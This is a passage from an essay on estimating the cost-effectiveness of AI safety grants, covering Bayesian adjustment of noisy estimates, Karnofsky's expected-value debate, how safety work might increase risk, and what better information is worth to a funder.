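| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the adjustment narrows the gaps between them but doesn't change their order. Otherwise it can reverse the order. A programme estimated at 10 with an error of 0.25 has an adjusted median of 6.3, higher than the 2.5 for a programme estimated at 100 with an error of 1. The same reversal may occur when a funder compares a well-studied training course with a speculative research agenda.

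She can estimate the prior from the programmes themselves. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (2025) develops this approach for a government with noisy estimates of the costs and benefits of many policies. It finds that uncertainty matters even to a planner who is indifferent to risk, because it determines how much she should trust each estimate. According to the review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), this approach can come close to the best possible allocation, while using the raw estimates may fail.

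For a rough version using the Center for AI Safety's evaluations, take the results for the seven real programmes, which have a standard deviation of about 1.28 on the log10 scale, or a variance of 1.64. If errors have a variance of 1, the true values account for the other 0.64, and each estimate gets a weight of 0.64/1.64, or 0.39. The NeurIPS social's advantage over the Atlas Fellowship then falls from 6,000-fold to about 30-fold. The error variance is an assumption, and seven programmes provide little data for estimating a prior.

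How carefully a funder needs to correct her estimates depends on how she will use them. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows, for randomised experiments, that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to pick the best option or to estimate how good the chosen option is. A funder dividing a fixed AI safety budget mainly needs to rank the options correctly, while one deciding whether to fund AI safety at all also needs an accurate estimate of the top option's value.

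### Karnofsky's argument and the replies

Holden Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply several rough guesses and act on the product. In one of his examples, a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more, but someone who takes estimates literally would have to choose the new one.

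A beer-rating site he cites solves this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

His most controversial example is a stranger who demands money and threatens some enormous harm. Suppose the claimed value of paying is X, the error in that claim also has a standard deviation of X, and the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted value is

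X / (X² + 1),

which is 0.5 when X is 1 but only about 0.01 when X is 100. The more extravagant the claim, the less it should count. Karnofsky was also answering people who said that charities working against human extinction must be the best because the stakes are so high.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates and already did so informally. He objected that Karnofsky did not separate whether to maximise expected value from how to calculate it. He also rejected the bell curve for cases like the stranger's threat.

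The second objection is the important one for AI safety. On a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is e^50 times less likely than the mean, so a funder who starts from that prior has practically ruled out extraordinary opportunities before looking for them. If the funder instead thinks a claimed value of X has one chance in 10,000 of being right, and that paying is otherwise worthless, the expected value is X/10,000, which keeps rising with X. Karnofsky considered discounts of that kind far too small. The disagreement is narrower for somebody who already accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, because she has accepted the high stakes and only has to doubt whether a particular grant changes the odds.

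Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior expectation depends on the spread of the prior. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed it described a charity in the top 5 per cent. The prior expectation is then about $4,500 per life if the middle 95 per cent of charities span a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, and $260 if they span a tenfold range. Nobody has measured that range for AI safety programmes.

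A funder can also adjust an estimate too much. An evaluator who lowered it because it looked too good has already applied a prior, so shrinking it again counts the same doubt twice.

Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, and the formula does the same. If four independent estimates for a programme are all 100, each with an error of 1, their average has an error of 0.5, and the adjusted median rises from 2.5 for a single estimate to 10. Four estimates based on the same guess about the effect of doubling the field would raise the median much less.

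### When extra work does harm

Some safety work may increase the risk. A model that only uses values on a log10 scale, as in the examples above, can't include that possibility however many draws it makes, because a programme's value on that scale can't be negative.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop it, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. A commenter on Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT's release had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. A reply argued that the effect was not counterfactual, because people would have discovered anyway what such models could do, probably when GPT-4 came out. Christiano thought that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the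 time, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture rejects the claim that advancing capabilities does little harm if somebody else would soon have done the same work.

Safety research could also do harm by removing a reason for caution. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai divides safety problems into legible ones, which company leaders and governments can understand, and illegible ones, which they are likely to overlook. If leaders won't deploy a system until its legible problems are solved, solving them brings deployment forward while the illegible ones remain unsolved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. His argument depends on leaders waiting. If competition would make them deploy anyway, solving a legible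 problem removes a danger without bringing deployment forward much.

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Without regulation, the argument goes, only cautious companies adopt the safeguards that researchers recommend, which slows them down and lets reckless companies take the lead. The premise that safety slows a company down is perhaps the weakest, according to the post. If the argument is right, research and policy are complements in a stronger sense than before, because enforcement could turn the value of research from negative to positive.

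Greenblatt and Stastny want to deliberately advance some capabilities so that AI systems become good at safety research before they reach more dangerous milestones. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* replies that the same weaknesses, such as poor reasoning on questions without a checkable answer, hold back both safety research and AI development. It does not claim with confidence that such work is harmful on balance, but argues that the risk is unnecessary when other projects look equally promising. It also points out that if this work is easy to advance and overlaps with general capabilities, people can't consistently expect it to have no effect on general capabilities. A Monte Carlo model should therefore treat the benefit to safety research and the acceleration of general capabilities as positively correlated.

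A model can account for a grant that speeds up AI by subtracting the safety work the field loses when AI arrives earlier. Suppose a $1 million grant adds $0.8 million of relevant safety work, and the rest of the field does $1.8 billion of it a year, or $0.8 million about every four hours. If the grant also brings advanced AI forward by four hours, the gain and the loss cancel, regardless of how much a doubling of safety work would achieve.

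Most grants probably bring AI forward by less than four hours. If companies spend $500 billion a year on AI, and the $1 million grant sped it up as much per dollar as their spending does, the grant would bring AI forward by about a minute. To cancel its benefit, the grant would have to speed up AI more than 200 times as much per dollar as ordinary commercial spending. Most safety projects won't, but a rare technique that everybody copies could. According to the post on differential acceleration, one example is telling a model to think step by step, a simple prompt that led to reasoning models.

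These rare cases can determine whether a project's expected value is positive or negative. Suppose a project has a 90 per cent chance of an effect of +1 and a 10 per cent chance of an effect ten times as large. If the large effect is certain to be good, the expected value is 1.9. If it is as likely to be harmful as helpful, the expected value is 0.9, and if it is certain to be harmful, the expected value is −0.1. A funder should therefore ask whether a project's largest effects would be good, as well as how often it would help.

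A harmless project can also have a negative marginal value if it displaces better work. In the earlier example with three programmes, training was worth 0.00038 points per $1 million and research 0.00070. If the training programme uses a grant to hire researchers away from their projects and nobody replaces them, the net effect is −0.00032 points per $1 million.

### What a better estimate is worth

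Before choosing, the funder could pay for better information. Its value depends on how likely it is to change her decision and how much better the new decision would be.

In the three-programme example, at a 40 per cent chance of early AI, the next $1 million removes 0.00070 points of risk if spent on research and 0.00059 if spent on policy. Suppose she doesn't know how effective policy work is. It is equally likely to achieve half as much as she assumed or one and a half times as much, so its value is either 0.00030 or 0.00089. The average is still 0.00059, so without more information she should still choose research.

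If a study could tell her which is true, she would choose policy half the time and research half the time, for an average of 0.00079 points. That is 13 per cent more than research alone. Since the study comes out of the same budget, she should pay at most about $117,000 of her million for it. A less reliable study is worth much less:

| How often the study is right | Most she should pay from $1m |
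|---|---|
| Always | $117,000 |
| 80% | $46,000 |
| 70% | $6,000 |
| 65% | Nothing |

A study that is right 65 per cent of the time would give her some evidence, but not enough to change her decision, because research would stay ahead even after a favourable result. She also has no reason to pay for a study of training with the same range of uncertainty. Even at one and a half times its assumed effectiveness, training would be worth only 0.00057 points, which is less than research.

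Better forecasts could be worth more. Suppose new evidence would move the funder's probability of early AI from 40 per cent to either 10 per cent or 70 per cent, with equal chances. At 10 per cent she would switch to training, so the evidence is worth up to about $136,000 of her $1 million. A large funder could pay proportionately more until diminishing returns began to matter, and a published forecast would also help every other funder. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought some inputs might be easy to improve just by getting people to share the reasons for their estimates.

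A large change in a funder's estimate of risk can leave her ranking of programmes unchanged. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. If a funder did the same, the value of every programme that removes a fixed share of that risk would fall about sevenfold. The order of those programmes would stay the same, though she might now prefer a different cause.

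These calculations also tend to overstate what the information is worth when the estimates for each option are noisy because, like Gelman's tree, they average the estimated value of the best option over several possible results.

### Whether the model should decide

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, comes closest to relying on the model alone. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, he called the Bayesian remedy "rather straightforward". With this remedy, the funder adjusts every estimate and picks the programme with the highest adjusted value. Nate Soares, who later led the same institute, argued that people have to turn all their uncertainty into probabilities anyway to act.

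Christian Smith, who worked on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, disputes both claims in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The remedy needs a record of past estimates and measured results, which donors seldom have. He also doubts that vague beliefs contain a usable probability. Atheists asked for the chance that God exists might answer anything from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent, and few could say why they chose their figure. Smith would use several models and also survey experts, and he trusts an opportunity more if it looks good by several of these methods.

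Karnofsky also wants models to inform the decision. He wrote that GiveWell calculates what it can but that every recommendation relies heavily on intuition, and he thought that formalising his prior could make it less accurate. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post and now heads Anthropic, defended this position in the comments. He read Karnofsky as saying that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but that explicit calculations generally mislead because they are too hard to do well.

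Hazem makes the most modest claim, keeping the career calculator only as an illustration. A model used this way doesn't produce a recommendation, but two people can use it to find the input they disagree on.

Soares is right that a funder's choice implies a belief. If she prefers research to training in the three-programme example, she is acting as though the chance of early AI is above 22 per cent, which is useful to know. But her estimate of that chance may still be too inaccurate to settle the matter. How much she should rely on a model depends on the size of the gap compared with the errors. Research leads policy in that example by 19 per cent, but with a weight of 0.2 on the estimates, the lead shrinks to less than 4 per cent, and knowing which team is better run would matter more. A gap of several thousandfold, like the one between the social and the Atlas Fellowship, can remain large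 after a heavy discount and should change where she looks for grants.

She could set the discount more accurately if she wrote down an estimate before each grant and scored it afterwards. She may never be able to score her estimates of reductions in extinction risk, but she can check how many people a course brought into the field, or whether a company adopted a technique, and learn from those cases how large her errors usually are.
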